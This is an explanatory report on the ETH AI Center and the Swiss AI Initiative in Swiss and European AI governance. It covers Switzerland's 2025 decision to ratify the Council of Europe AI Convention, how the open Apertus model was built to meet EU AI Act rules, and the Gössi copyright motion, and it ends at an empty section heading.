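# The ETH AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative in Swiss and European AI governance

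## The institutions and Swiss AI policy before 2025

The ETH AI Center is the hub for artificial intelligence research at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. ETH Zurich and the other institute, EPFL in Lausanne, jointly lead the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme. Its researchers develop large AI models on a public supercomputer and, where possible, publish them for anyone to use. In *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, Anchisi (2026) describes the programme's language model, Apertus, as the work of a group at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

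Switzerland is outside the European Union but trades heavily with it, so European rules on AI matter to Swiss companies and universities. It has no general AI law, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). The government made its basic choice, to ratify a European treaty on AI, only in February 2025. By then the ETH AI Center was more than four years old and the Swiss AI Initiative had finished its first phase.

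### The ETH AI Center

ETH Zurich opened the ETH AI Center in October 2020 with a core of 29 professors from seven departments, who worked on fundamentals such as machine learning, perception and language understanding. Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, became its chair. Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had just headed the Swiss branch of Magic Leap, became executive director. According to ETH Zurich's *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), the center would award fellowships to young scientists, help start-ups to form, run joint projects with outside experts and join ELLIS, a European network of AI research groups. The closest the announcement came to giving the center a policy task was a statement by Detlef Günther, then the university's vice president for research, that it would intensify its dialogue with "business, politics and society".

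The center grew quickly. By December 2021 it had about 102 professors from all 16 departments of the university, along with 17 doctoral students and 8 postdoctoral researchers on its fellowship programme. Private donors and a foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung, funded those fellowships, according to ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021). In a job notice of May 2026, the ETH AI Center (2026) reported more than 120 professors and over 1,500 associated doctoral students and postdocs. These are counts of affiliated people, most of whom work in their own departments, so they are a poor guide to the center's staff or budget.

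A second notice from the same year, ETH AI Center's *Academic Programs Lead*, illustrates the center's daily work. The lead runs computing-time grants, helps professors write large funding proposals, manages an exchange with Stanford and develops courses in AI engineering and entrepreneurship. Neither job involves advising lawmakers, though two notices are a small sample.

### The Swiss AI Initiative

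ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023. Its main asset was time on Alps, a new supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. CSCS, part of ETH Zurich, operates the machine. The two universities set aside ten million GPU hours for the first twelve months. EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), a repost of the launch release, equates this to one GPU running at full load for over 1,100 years. It is also equivalent to using the whole computer for about 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

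At the launch, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that a handful of multinationals owned most computing power of this kind and that science should not leave the field to them. Jan Hesthaven, then provost of EPFL, stressed openness, saying that everyone should be able to understand how developers trained a model and on what data. More than 75 professors from around a dozen universities and research institutes had joined by then. The first phase ran until September 2024. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Leveraging the world's most AI-capable supercomputer* divides it into five "vertical" activities, which aimed at models for particular domains, and five "horizontal" ones that cut across them.

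The ETH Board, which supervises the two institutes and their sister research institutes (together the "ETH Domain"), granted the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, or about CHF 5 million a year. The Swiss AI Initiative now describes the GPU hours and the grant together as its seed investment, but the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* shows that the board approved the grant after December 2023, when the computing time was already in place. Contributions from the two universities and outside money supplement the grant. The telecommunications company Swisscom, for instance, joined as a partner in May 2025 (Swisscom, 2025).

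The initiative says it draws on over 800 researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions, including 70 professors who specialise in AI. It also calls itself the world's largest open-source effort for foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, but it offers no ranking to support this claim. It works much like a research funder, issuing calls for proposals and awarding computing time to the winners. Its third call for large projects closed in March 2026, with a planned start in July.

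### How the two are connected

The ETH AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative are separate, though many of the same people are involved in both. The Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), which ETH Zurich and EPFL founded after the initiative's launch, links the two. SNAI operates the initiative and draws on the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne, which both keep their own local programmes.

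The two universities share control evenly. Ilic became executive co-director of SNAI alongside Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche of the EPFL AI Center. A steering committee sets the initiative's direction and allocates resources. Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists three voting members from each center, including Krause from Zurich, and a non-voting observer from CSCS. ETH AI Center staff also run SNAI's starting grants of GPU time and organise the governance meetings with EPFL.

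The ETH AI Center is one of two partners that run the Swiss AI Initiative, and it does not own the initiative. The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* names eight academic leads for the project to build an open Swiss language model. One of them, Imanol Schlag, is listed under the ETH AI Center. Three others come from elsewhere at ETH Zurich, three from EPFL and one from HES-SO, a university of applied sciences in western Switzerland. Calling the model a product of the ETH AI Center therefore leaves out most of the people who led the work. The center's fellowships and start-up support began three years before the initiative and are not part of it.

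### The center's policy work before 2025

The AI Policy Summit, a yearly conference for regulators, companies and researchers, has caused similar confusion. Its partner at ETH is the Center for Law and Economics, a group of legal scholars and economists separate from the ETH AI Center, but the organisers of a 2024 workshop called the conference the "ETH AI Summit". The group has worked with RegHorizon, a Swiss think tank and advisory firm, since 2019, according to RegHorizon's *Shaping the future of AI together*. The first conference took place online in November 2020, a month after the ETH AI Center opened, and RegHorizon's programme lists no role for the new center.

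The center's later appearances at the conference were modest. In 2021 Ilic sat on one of six panels, discussing how small companies and start-ups can prepare for AI and take part in policy debates, according to RegHorizon's *2nd AI POLICY CONFERENCE*. In 2022 the conference held its one in-person day in collaboration with the center's AI+X Summit, according to RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2022*. The 2023 agenda does not mention the center. In 2024 Antoine Bosselut of EPFL gave a talk on the Swiss AI Initiative, as RegHorizon's *AI Policy Summit 2024* records. Ties became closer only after 2024, and the conference is now part of the Zurich AI Festival, which the ETH AI Center helps to organise.

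The conference was still important because it gave the people writing Europe's AI rules a place to meet, and ETH Zurich's law and economics group deserves the credit for that. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act, spoke there in 2021 and 2023. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the negotiations on the AI Convention, was on a panel every year from 2021 to 2024.

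Krause's work for the United Nations is the most prominent policy role connected with the center. In October 2023 he joined the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries who had twelve months to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. ELLIS (2023) announced the appointment with his title as chair of the ETH AI Center, while the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him only as a professor at ETH Zurich. According to the group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their organisations, and did not have to endorse every point in the report. The appointment shows that the UN valued Krause's expertise, but it did not give the center a seat on the body.

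The public record for the years before 2025 therefore contains only a panel speaker, a shared conference day and the chair's personal appointment. Researchers may well have also advised officials informally, but such advice is seldom recorded.

### How Switzerland makes policy

The Federal Council, the Swiss government, consists of seven ministers with equal votes. Most federal laws begin as a draft in one of their departments. Parliament can also compel the Federal Council to act by adopting a motion in both chambers. Significant drafts then go out for consultation, in which anyone can comment, including cantons, parties and interest groups. The Federal Council revises the text and sends it to parliament, where the National Council and the Council of States must agree on identical wording.

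Voters can still overturn a law after parliament passes it. A law goes to a referendum if 50,000 citizens sign a demand within 100 days of its publication, and a constitutional amendment always does. Citizens can also demand a referendum on a treaty that requires new federal laws to put it into effect, so the procedure is relevant to the AI Convention. The legislative process takes years. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the bill that follows from the government's February 2025 decision was due to reach consultation only by the end of 2026, and consultation takes place before parliament receives the bill.

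ETH Zurich and EPFL have no formal place in this sequence beyond the right to comment. They are federal institutions funded mostly by the federal government, but the law gives them autonomy in research and teaching. The ETH Board, rather than a minister, appoints their professors on the application of the two presidents (ETH Board, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2026). When Wolfrum said at the launch of the Swiss AI Initiative that independent science was the only way to guarantee "Switzerland's digital sovereignty", he was giving a university's view, not the government's, even though public money paid for the supercomputer.

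### Two European texts

The AI Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. Its full title is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The organisation set up a negotiating committee at the beginning of 2022, and in April the committee elected Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of OFCOM, as its chair. Switzerland also had its own delegation, whose mandate the government approved that September (Federal Council, *Switzerland's participation in negotiations on artificial intelligence*, 2022). As chair, Schneider had considerable influence over how the talks were run, but the content depended on what the states could accept. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds only states that ratify it, and they must implement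 its principles through national law and other measures.

The EU AI Act, also from 2024, is closer to a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI outright. For high-risk uses, a provider must show that its system meets set requirements before putting it on the market. The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024, and The Swiss Times' *Switzerland analyzes the European AI regulation* (2024) named education and health as areas with strict rules. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The Act applies directly in EU member states but not in Switzerland, though a Swiss provider that places a model on the EU market must comply with it.

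### The order of November 2023

Before these texts were final, Swiss federal policy on AI consisted mainly of a working group's report from 2019 and guidelines from 2020 for the federal administration. Pressure for firmer rules came from inside the government. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, told a Sunday newspaper in November 2023 that Switzerland needed AI regulation and a kind of appeal body. The Swiss Times' *Federal Councillor Rösti* (2023) reported that he could imagine adopting the EU's rules but did not want to hinder innovation.

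Ten days later, on 22 November, the Federal Council (2023) ordered Rösti's department to prepare an overview of the options by the end of 2024. The officials were to start from existing Swiss law and identify approaches compatible with both the AI Convention and the EU AI Act, neither of which was yet complete. They were to consider fundamental rights above all, but also technical standards, the cost of each approach and the institutions it would need. OFCOM and the Europe Division of the foreign ministry took the lead. The Federal Council also involved the federal administration's AI bodies and the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum where people outside government can follow and discuss digital policy. The order did not name ETH Zurich, EPFL or the ETH AI Center.

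The order was meant to let the Federal Council issue "a concrete mandate for an AI regulatory proposal in 2025" and decide which department would be responsible for what. It did not commit Switzerland to passing a law. Twelve days later, ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative. Neither the government nor the universities linked the two decisions in their announcements.

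## The 2025 decision to ratify the AI Convention and its implementation

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention, to amend existing laws mostly sector by sector, and to do without a Swiss version of the EU AI Act. It chose from the options in an overview that it had ordered in November 2023 and that OFCOM published the same day as the decision. Switzerland signed the treaty in March 2025. The draft law to implement it is now due in spring 2027.

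### The options in the overview

OFCOM (BAKOM in German) published the overview as *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). A coordination group of about 25 federal offices prepared it, drawing on a legal analysis by the Federal Office of Justice, a review of 20 countries and a survey of the federal administration. Of the 66 federal bodies surveyed, 41 replied, and most of those thought that regulating AI purely sector by sector would not be enough.

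Under the purely sectoral approach, the lightest of the three options, each office would go on adapting the laws in its own field, and Switzerland would not ratify the Convention. The officials expected this option to cost the least and leave companies the most freedom. They also expected it to produce gaps and contradictions on problems common to all fields, such as whether people can understand how an AI system reached a decision about them.

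The middle option was to ratify the Convention while the sectoral work continued. The treaty leaves states much freedom in how they carry it out, so the officials outlined two ways to implement it, one minimal and one more extensive.

| | Minimal version | More extensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems too |
| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited group of companies | More companies, in more detail, possibly with an authority's approval |
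| Discrimination | No expansion of constitutional guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against private discrimination |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, with power to investigate but not to sanction | Wider powers, possibly including sanctions |
| Federal coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The most extensive option added product regulation modelled on the EU AI Act. Switzerland would sort AI systems into risk classes and impose duties on their suppliers and users in both the public and private sectors. Officials could not estimate what any of the options would cost Switzerland. As a guide, they cited the EU's forecast that compliance would add up to 4–5% to investment in high-risk systems and conformity assessments another 2–5%. Swiss companies already subject to the EU rules would probably pay nothing extra.

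### What the Federal Council decided

The Federal Council took the middle option. It adopted the overview's three aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and to increase public trust in AI. Economic freedom is a constitutional right in Switzerland, so the second aim includes protecting companies from excessive regulation as well as people from harmful uses of AI.

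Changes to the law are to be as sector-specific as possible. General rules are to cover only central areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as voluntary declarations and industry agreements, will accompany the legal changes. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025), work also continues on rules for particular sectors, including healthcare and transport.

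How much the bill would require of companies remained open. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the law firm CMS expected the new rules to apply primarily to federal authorities, with the cantons responsible for their own. Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026) likewise describes state bodies as the Convention's main addressees. Both readings are closer to the minimal version than to the extensive one.

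*Swiss AI Regulation*, by the law firm Homburger, summed up the decision as "no Swiss AI Act". That is right if an "AI Act" means a general product regime with risk classes. A new statute is still possible, because the overview left open whether the Convention's rules should go into existing laws or a separate one.

### What the Convention requires

The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, after negotiations among 57 states. It covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and commits states to seven principles. CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists these as human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. States must also give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, assess the risks of AI systems and set up effective supervision.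 The treaty does not ban any use of AI outright, but states must examine whether they need bans or moratoria. Their measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely.

These obligations apply directly to public authorities. For private companies, a state must address the risks in a way consistent with the treaty's purpose and declare which measures it will use. The Federal Office of Justice concluded that in Switzerland this requirement would matter only where fundamental rights have "horizontal effect", meaning that they apply between private parties. They usually take effect through an ordinary law. For example, an employee whose employer intrudes on her privacy relies on a rule of private law, not on the constitution itself. The office thought self-regulation by companies would not satisfy the treaty, so the state would still have to act within those limits.

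The officials found that Swiss law already meets the treaty's requirements on the integrity of democratic processes and on public consultation about AI. They found existing rules too weak on transparency, safe innovation, remedies and procedural safeguards, which include telling people they are dealing with a machine. The largest gaps concerned risk assessment and supervision. The data protection act requires impact assessments in some cases, but Switzerland has no general framework for assessing AI systems and no mechanism to check compliance with the treaty.

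The Convention does not cover national defence. States do not have to apply it to matters of national security, but they must still meet their existing human rights obligations. Research and development is also exempt, with exceptions that matter for universities.

### What the research exemption means for a university

Article 3 of the Convention exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, except for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A university that trains a language model on a supercomputer, compares training methods and measures the results internally is therefore outside the treaty. If it tested the unfinished model on real applicants for student places, the exemption would probably not cover that test. Data protection and copyright law apply to the training in either case.

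It is harder to determine whether the Convention applies to publishing the model. The Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A public chat service built on the model fits that definition and is available for use. A file of model weights fits less clearly because it does nothing until someone runs it. The Swiss bill could settle whether the definition covers published weights, which matters to universities that release open models.

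The position of an authority that uses the model is much simpler. If a federal office used it to sort benefit applications, the office would be using AI in an official decision, so the Convention's duties would apply to it regardless of who had trained the model or why. The office would have to assess the risks of that use, make it transparent and give applicants a way to challenge the result. Good documentation from the university would help with the assessment but could not replace it, because the risks depend on what the office does with the model. A cantonal office would follow its canton's rules.

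CMS expected authorities to pass on the Convention's obligations by contract to the companies they buy AI from. A university that supplied a model on similar terms could face the same clauses.

### Signature and the draft law

Albert Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. The signature alone does not bind Switzerland, because parliament must still approve ratification and a referendum could follow.

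The Convention enters into force internationally about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. OFCOM's October 2026 update gives no date for this.

The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the law with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. Consultation on the draft has slipped from the end of 2026 to spring 2027, according to OFCOM. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. An earlier list from the Federal Chancellery left out risk assessment. Its addition is probably not a change of policy, since Switzerland could hardly ratify the treaty without rules on risk assessment.

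In 2025, Homburger anticipated more specific measures, namely compulsory labels for AI-generated content, rules for political advertising on social media and possibly limits on surveillance such as facial recognition. The five headings could cover the labels and the surveillance limits, but political advertising fits less obviously. Parliament is unlikely to begin its debate before late 2027.

### The non-binding measures

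Voluntary measures were supposed to fill some of that time. On 10 February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting of the government's digital advisory board on these measures, with guests from politics, business, academia and civil society. They broadly welcomed the combination of law and voluntary commitments, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). The argument for combining them was that an industry can adopt a code long before parliament passes a law.

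Sperlich reported in *Swiss media industry adopts AI code* that the industry adopted a code of conduct based on the Convention in May 2026. The publishers' association, the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the news agency Keystone-SDA drew up the code, which media companies were to implement by the end of the year. According to Swissinfo, readers complain first to the company and then, in serious or unresolved cases, to an independent ombudsman, who will publish an annual report. This complaints procedure makes the code more than a statement of principles. The media industry is also well suited to self-regulation because it is small and its products are public. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program is much less likely than a reader to notice grounds for complaint.

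On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of two documents from OFCOM. One is a guide for associations and companies on writing an AI code of conduct. It offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for agreeing on a code. An association can begin with a short set of commitments or adopt a fuller text, but the guide requires neither.

The other document is a report, based on a survey of all federal agencies, on current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the stocktaking is meant to show where authorities work with AI and where the risks lie.

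The 2024 survey behind the original overview shows how varied such measures can be. The federal police had written rules on responsible AI into the contract for a new fingerprint identification system. The energy office was reviewing standards and practices abroad to see whether its sector needed rules. The financial supervisor was already dealing with AI risks as part of its ordinary work. Switzerland already regulates AI to some extent through decisions like these, but an outsider would struggle to follow them without a common inventory.

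### The dispute over light regulation

Business groups welcomed the February 2025 decision. The national business federation, economiesuisse, argued in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* that existing laws could already deal with many questions about AI. The government's analysis lends this some support. Swiss liability law relies on general clauses that courts can apply to new technology, and criminal law generally covers intentional offences committed using an AI system. On this view, targeted amendments can close the remaining gaps without making every company sort its software into risk classes. Homburger added that the approach should avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning burdens on Swiss companies beyond those their EU competitors face.

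The federation supported its case with the overview's statement that Switzerland's technology-neutral laws offer a stable foundation. But in the next sentence, the officials wrote that the law already needed changes and that the current framework was unlikely to achieve the three aims satisfactorily. The economic benefit of lighter rules is also uncertain. BAKOM found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the effects of the EU AI Act.

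In 2024, before the Federal Council's decision, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, published an appeal in which a broad coalition warned that AI can discriminate and called on the Council to act. The overview contains good evidence for this concern. The constitution forbids discrimination by the state, but Swiss law covers discrimination by private parties only in fragments. A bill aimed mainly at public authorities would leave much of that gap open, even though employers, banks and landlords also make decisions that can change someone's life. Supervisors who could not impose sanctions would have little leverage over a company that ignored them.

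Defenders of the approach can reply that the Convention does not allow Switzerland to leave companies entirely to themselves, and that the draft law is due to cover both non-discrimination and supervision. The government has not yet published the draft, so it is unclear how good that reply is. If the bill follows the minimal version, the critics will have been largely right about private discrimination. They already have a fair point about timing, since more than two years will have passed between the decision and the consultation, and the codes that the government has promoted in the meantime are voluntary.

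### Swiss exporters and mutual recognition

The EU AI Act covers Swiss companies that supply AI systems to the EU, the main foreign market for Swiss AI products, and those whose systems only produce output for use there. Light Swiss rules therefore bring these companies little benefit, and companies that serve only Swiss customers gain most from the Federal Council's restraint. The officials could not estimate how many products this involves.

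Some Swiss exporters of physical goods would also need a second product assessment. Under a mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU, a Swiss testing body can certify many products for both markets. The agreement covers about two-thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial goods by value. Twelve of its 20 product sectors, including machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, contain goods that the EU AI Act can treat as high-risk if they incorporate AI, but the agreement does not cover the Act's requirements. A Swiss lift manufacturer that used AI in a safety component would therefore need a second assessment from a body in the EU and an authorised representative there. According to the overview, this would apply from August 2027, the date then set in the Act.

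Swiss medical device makers have already lost the benefit of mutual recognition, even though Switzerland had adopted rules equivalent to the EU's. The EU declined to update its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland for its new medical device rules, which took effect in May 2021, because talks on the wider relationship had stalled.

This precedent is the best argument against copying the EU AI Act in 2025. Swiss companies would have borne the costs at once, while easier access to the EU market would have depended on a separate agreement. BAKOM thought mutual recognition could be extended to AI only once a new package of Swiss–EU agreements was in force, in 2028 at the earliest. In October 2025 the government still planned to send that package to parliament in March 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss–EU package* (2025).

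The package alone would not solve the problem, because the EU would also expect Swiss product rules equivalent to its own. The Federal Council could align the rules in the twelve affected sectors without adopting the rest of the EU AI Act. This would fit the Council's sectoral approach, but it would bring part of the Act into Swiss law.

### The role of ETH Zurich and EPFL

The overview mentions the Swiss AI Initiative once, in a chapter on promoting innovation, as an example of the AI competence centres that universities have created, which add to Switzerland's standing in the field. The passage concerns research, and the officials did not cite the initiative as a source of advice on regulation.

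Academics had chances to comment. OFCOM discussed the overview at several meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, and on 11 September 2024 Rösti invited experts from business, academia and civil society to debate the options. The overview does not name these experts, and the government's account of the February 2026 meeting does not name the academics who attended. People from ETH Zurich or EPFL may have been among them, but the record shows no direct role for either university or their AI centers in the overview or the work that followed.

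## Apertus, the EU AI Act and the copyright dispute

In September 2025, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS released Apertus, a language model they had designed to meet the rules of the EU AI Act. Seven months earlier, the Federal Council had decided against a Swiss version of the Act. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The developers trained both versions on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was in languages other than English.

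*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the model's technical report, calls the larger version the first fully open model of its scale. The team published the final weights, intermediate versions of the model, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL led the project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Ilic and Krause of the ETH AI Center were among the project's 12 advisors.

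### Why a Swiss model follows EU rules

Swiss providers must comply with the EU AI Act once they place a model on the EU market, which under the Act means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, though a university could argue that giving a model away is not commercial. The Apertus team uploaded its model to Hugging Face, a public repository, under a licence that allows commercial use. Swisscom offered the model to business customers from the first day, according to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*.

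The Act exempts models that serve only scientific research, and it does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market. The training runs on Alps therefore fell outside it. Publication probably ended the exemption, since the universities released Apertus for education, research and "broad societal and commercial applications".

There was also a practical reason to follow the Act. A European company that builds a product on Apertus has its own duties and needs to know what went into the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wanted their filtered training data to provide "a compliant basis for downstream development". The Federal Council's decision concerned domestic requirements under Swiss law, so it did not affect either reason.

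### The duties for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus was released. Providers of models already on the market got two more years to comply, but Apertus came out too late to qualify. Junge Welt's *Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025) reported that the authorities would begin checking models in August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from a provider and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

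An open-source model is exempt from some of these duties if anyone may use, change and redistribute it and its weights and architecture are public. Apertus appears to meet these conditions.

| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source model? | What the Apertus team did |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Published a detailed report, code and checkpoints anyway |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Published the same material |
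| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Removed websites that had opted out |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Published a summary, and named the datasets in its report |
| Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers | No | Not required |

The copyright policy must respect opt-outs under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner objects, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website.

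### The systemic-risk threshold

An open-source model loses the exemptions if it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make each prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. For the larger Apertus model, this gives:

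6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63% of the threshold, while the smaller model, at 7.2 × 10^23, reaches 7%. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with those before it. Attention adds at most about 8% for the dimensions that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report (80 layers, a width of 8,192 and passages of 4,096 tokens), which brings the total to roughly 6.8 × 10^24. The larger model is still well below the threshold for the presumption, although the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds.

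The Act counts training cumulatively, so an update could push a model over the threshold. In 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can process images and audio as well as text and is better at reasoning and using software tools. Jaggi described it in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) as building on the first release "rather than introducing an entirely new model". A 70-billion-parameter model would need another 7 to 9 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, about half the amount used in its original training. The announcement does not give the amount of extra training, but such upgrades usually take far less.

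Apertus 1.5 does not rival the strongest commercial models, and Schlag says competing with them is not the aim. The canton of Ticino runs a translation service for sensitive documents on the first version, and the Basel news outlet Bajour uses that version to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The team has also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker hardware.

### How the team prepared the data

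The team began with data that anyone can download, mostly from large archives of web pages. Publicly available data can still be under copyright; a newspaper article on an open website, for example, belongs to its publisher. The team was stricter with computer code and used only code under permissive licences.

The Apertus team then removed websites that had opted out. Site owners can post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not access. Most developers who respect these files apply the version in force when a page was collected, so later objections don't affect pages they already have. The Apertus team instead applied the January 2025 versions to everything collected since 2013. It checked the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. The filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

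The filter still includes text by default. If a site had no accessible robots.txt file, the team treated its text as available for training. The filter also misses copies of excluded articles on other sites.

To remove personal data, the team used software that searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. The team did not use it on code and mathematical texts, where it produced too many false alarms. Names and descriptions of people do not follow fixed patterns, so this method leaves them in place. Separate classifiers identified toxic text in nine languages, and the team removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

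The last safeguard was part of the training itself. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a passage, and after enough repetitions it can recite the passage word for word. Apertus used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation of the model's error:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The team left out about 2% of tokens, chosen by a calculation on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage repeats. The model never learns to predict those tokens and tends to depart from the original text when it reaches one.

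Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They report that the method suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 exposures. This is good evidence that the Goldfish objective suppresses recitation, but it does not stop a model from learning the facts in an article and restating them, which is a large part of what publishers object to.

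### What respecting opt-outs costs

Before the release, some of the same researchers measured how much performance a model loses when its developers respect opt-outs. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025), they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One learned from a full educational web collection, another from the same collection without the sites that had opted out, and a third from the collection without those sites or 1,158 news publishers.

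The unfiltered model averaged 42.5% across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the filtered model averaged 42.8%. Removing the news publishers barely changed the result. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because other sites republish the news or carry the same facts.

The filtered model's small lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, it would trail by about 0.3 points. Some tests were also too hard for models this small. Both models scored about 20% on one with five answer choices, which is no better than guessing. The study therefore supports the claim that respecting opt-outs reduces performance only slightly at this scale, but it is weaker evidence for a model almost 50 times larger.

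The filtered model's losses were clearer on facts from tables and lists and on false statements written to deceive it. In a second experiment, the researchers continued training a filtered model and added back sites that had opted out. The medical sites made a noticeable difference, so excluding them could weaken a medical model, though the opt-outs may hardly affect a general chatbot.

### Designed to comply

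EPFL says in its release announcement that the developers gave "due consideration" to Swiss data protection and copyright law and to the EU AI Act's transparency obligations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that their filtering choices "are designed to yield" models that comply with the Act's data provisions. Both statements are the developers' descriptions of their own work, and neither text cites a regulator's finding. The Act has no approval procedure for general-purpose models. Instead, a provider publishes its documents, and the Commission may investigate.

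The team published the public summary and a document on the EU's voluntary code of practice with the model, and both are also the team's own account. For Swiss law, the technical report refers readers to an assessment by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm VISCHER. Both lawyers advised the project, so their assessment is not independent either.

ETH Zurich researchers had already worked with the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI to develop a more systematic way to test models against the Act. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the Act's legal requirements into technical ones and matches them with existing tests. The suite has about 27 benchmarks, and none of the 12 models in the first round met all the requirements, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). COMPL-AI's developers found serious shortcomings in both the models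 and the benchmarks, and noted that companies might be able to show better compliance if they gave regulators information they keep private. COMPL-AI can find weaknesses in a model, but a good score would not legally establish that the model complies with the Act.

### The Gössi motion

Swiss copyright law is less clear than the EU's about whether developers may train on protected works. Some lawyers argue that training copies a work and therefore needs permission. Others reply that copyright does not apply because no person perceives the work, as the Swiss Federal Chancellery explains. An exception allows text and data mining for scientific research, but its drafters did not have AI training in mind, and only the courts can decide whether it applies.

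In December 2024 Petra Gössi, a Liberal member of the Council of States, submitted a motion to settle the matter in favour of rights holders. *Besserer Schutz des geistigen Eigentums vor KI-Missbrauch* (2025), a report by that chamber's science, education and culture committee (WBK-S), reproduces the original text, which required the owner's consent whenever a generative AI service read, processed and re-offered protected content. Such services could not rely on copyright exceptions, including the one for research. Swiss law would apply and Swiss courts would have jurisdiction whenever a service offered the content in Switzerland.

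The Federal Council recommended the motion on 19 February 2025, one week after it had chosen light regulation to help innovation. Homburger argued in *Copyright in the Age of AI* that the motion threatened this strategy. The two were in tension, because an opt-in rule would have been stricter than the EU's opt-out, and the Federal Council had just rejected the rest of the EU's approach as too heavy. The Council of States adopted the motion on 20 March.

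### The case for publishers and artists

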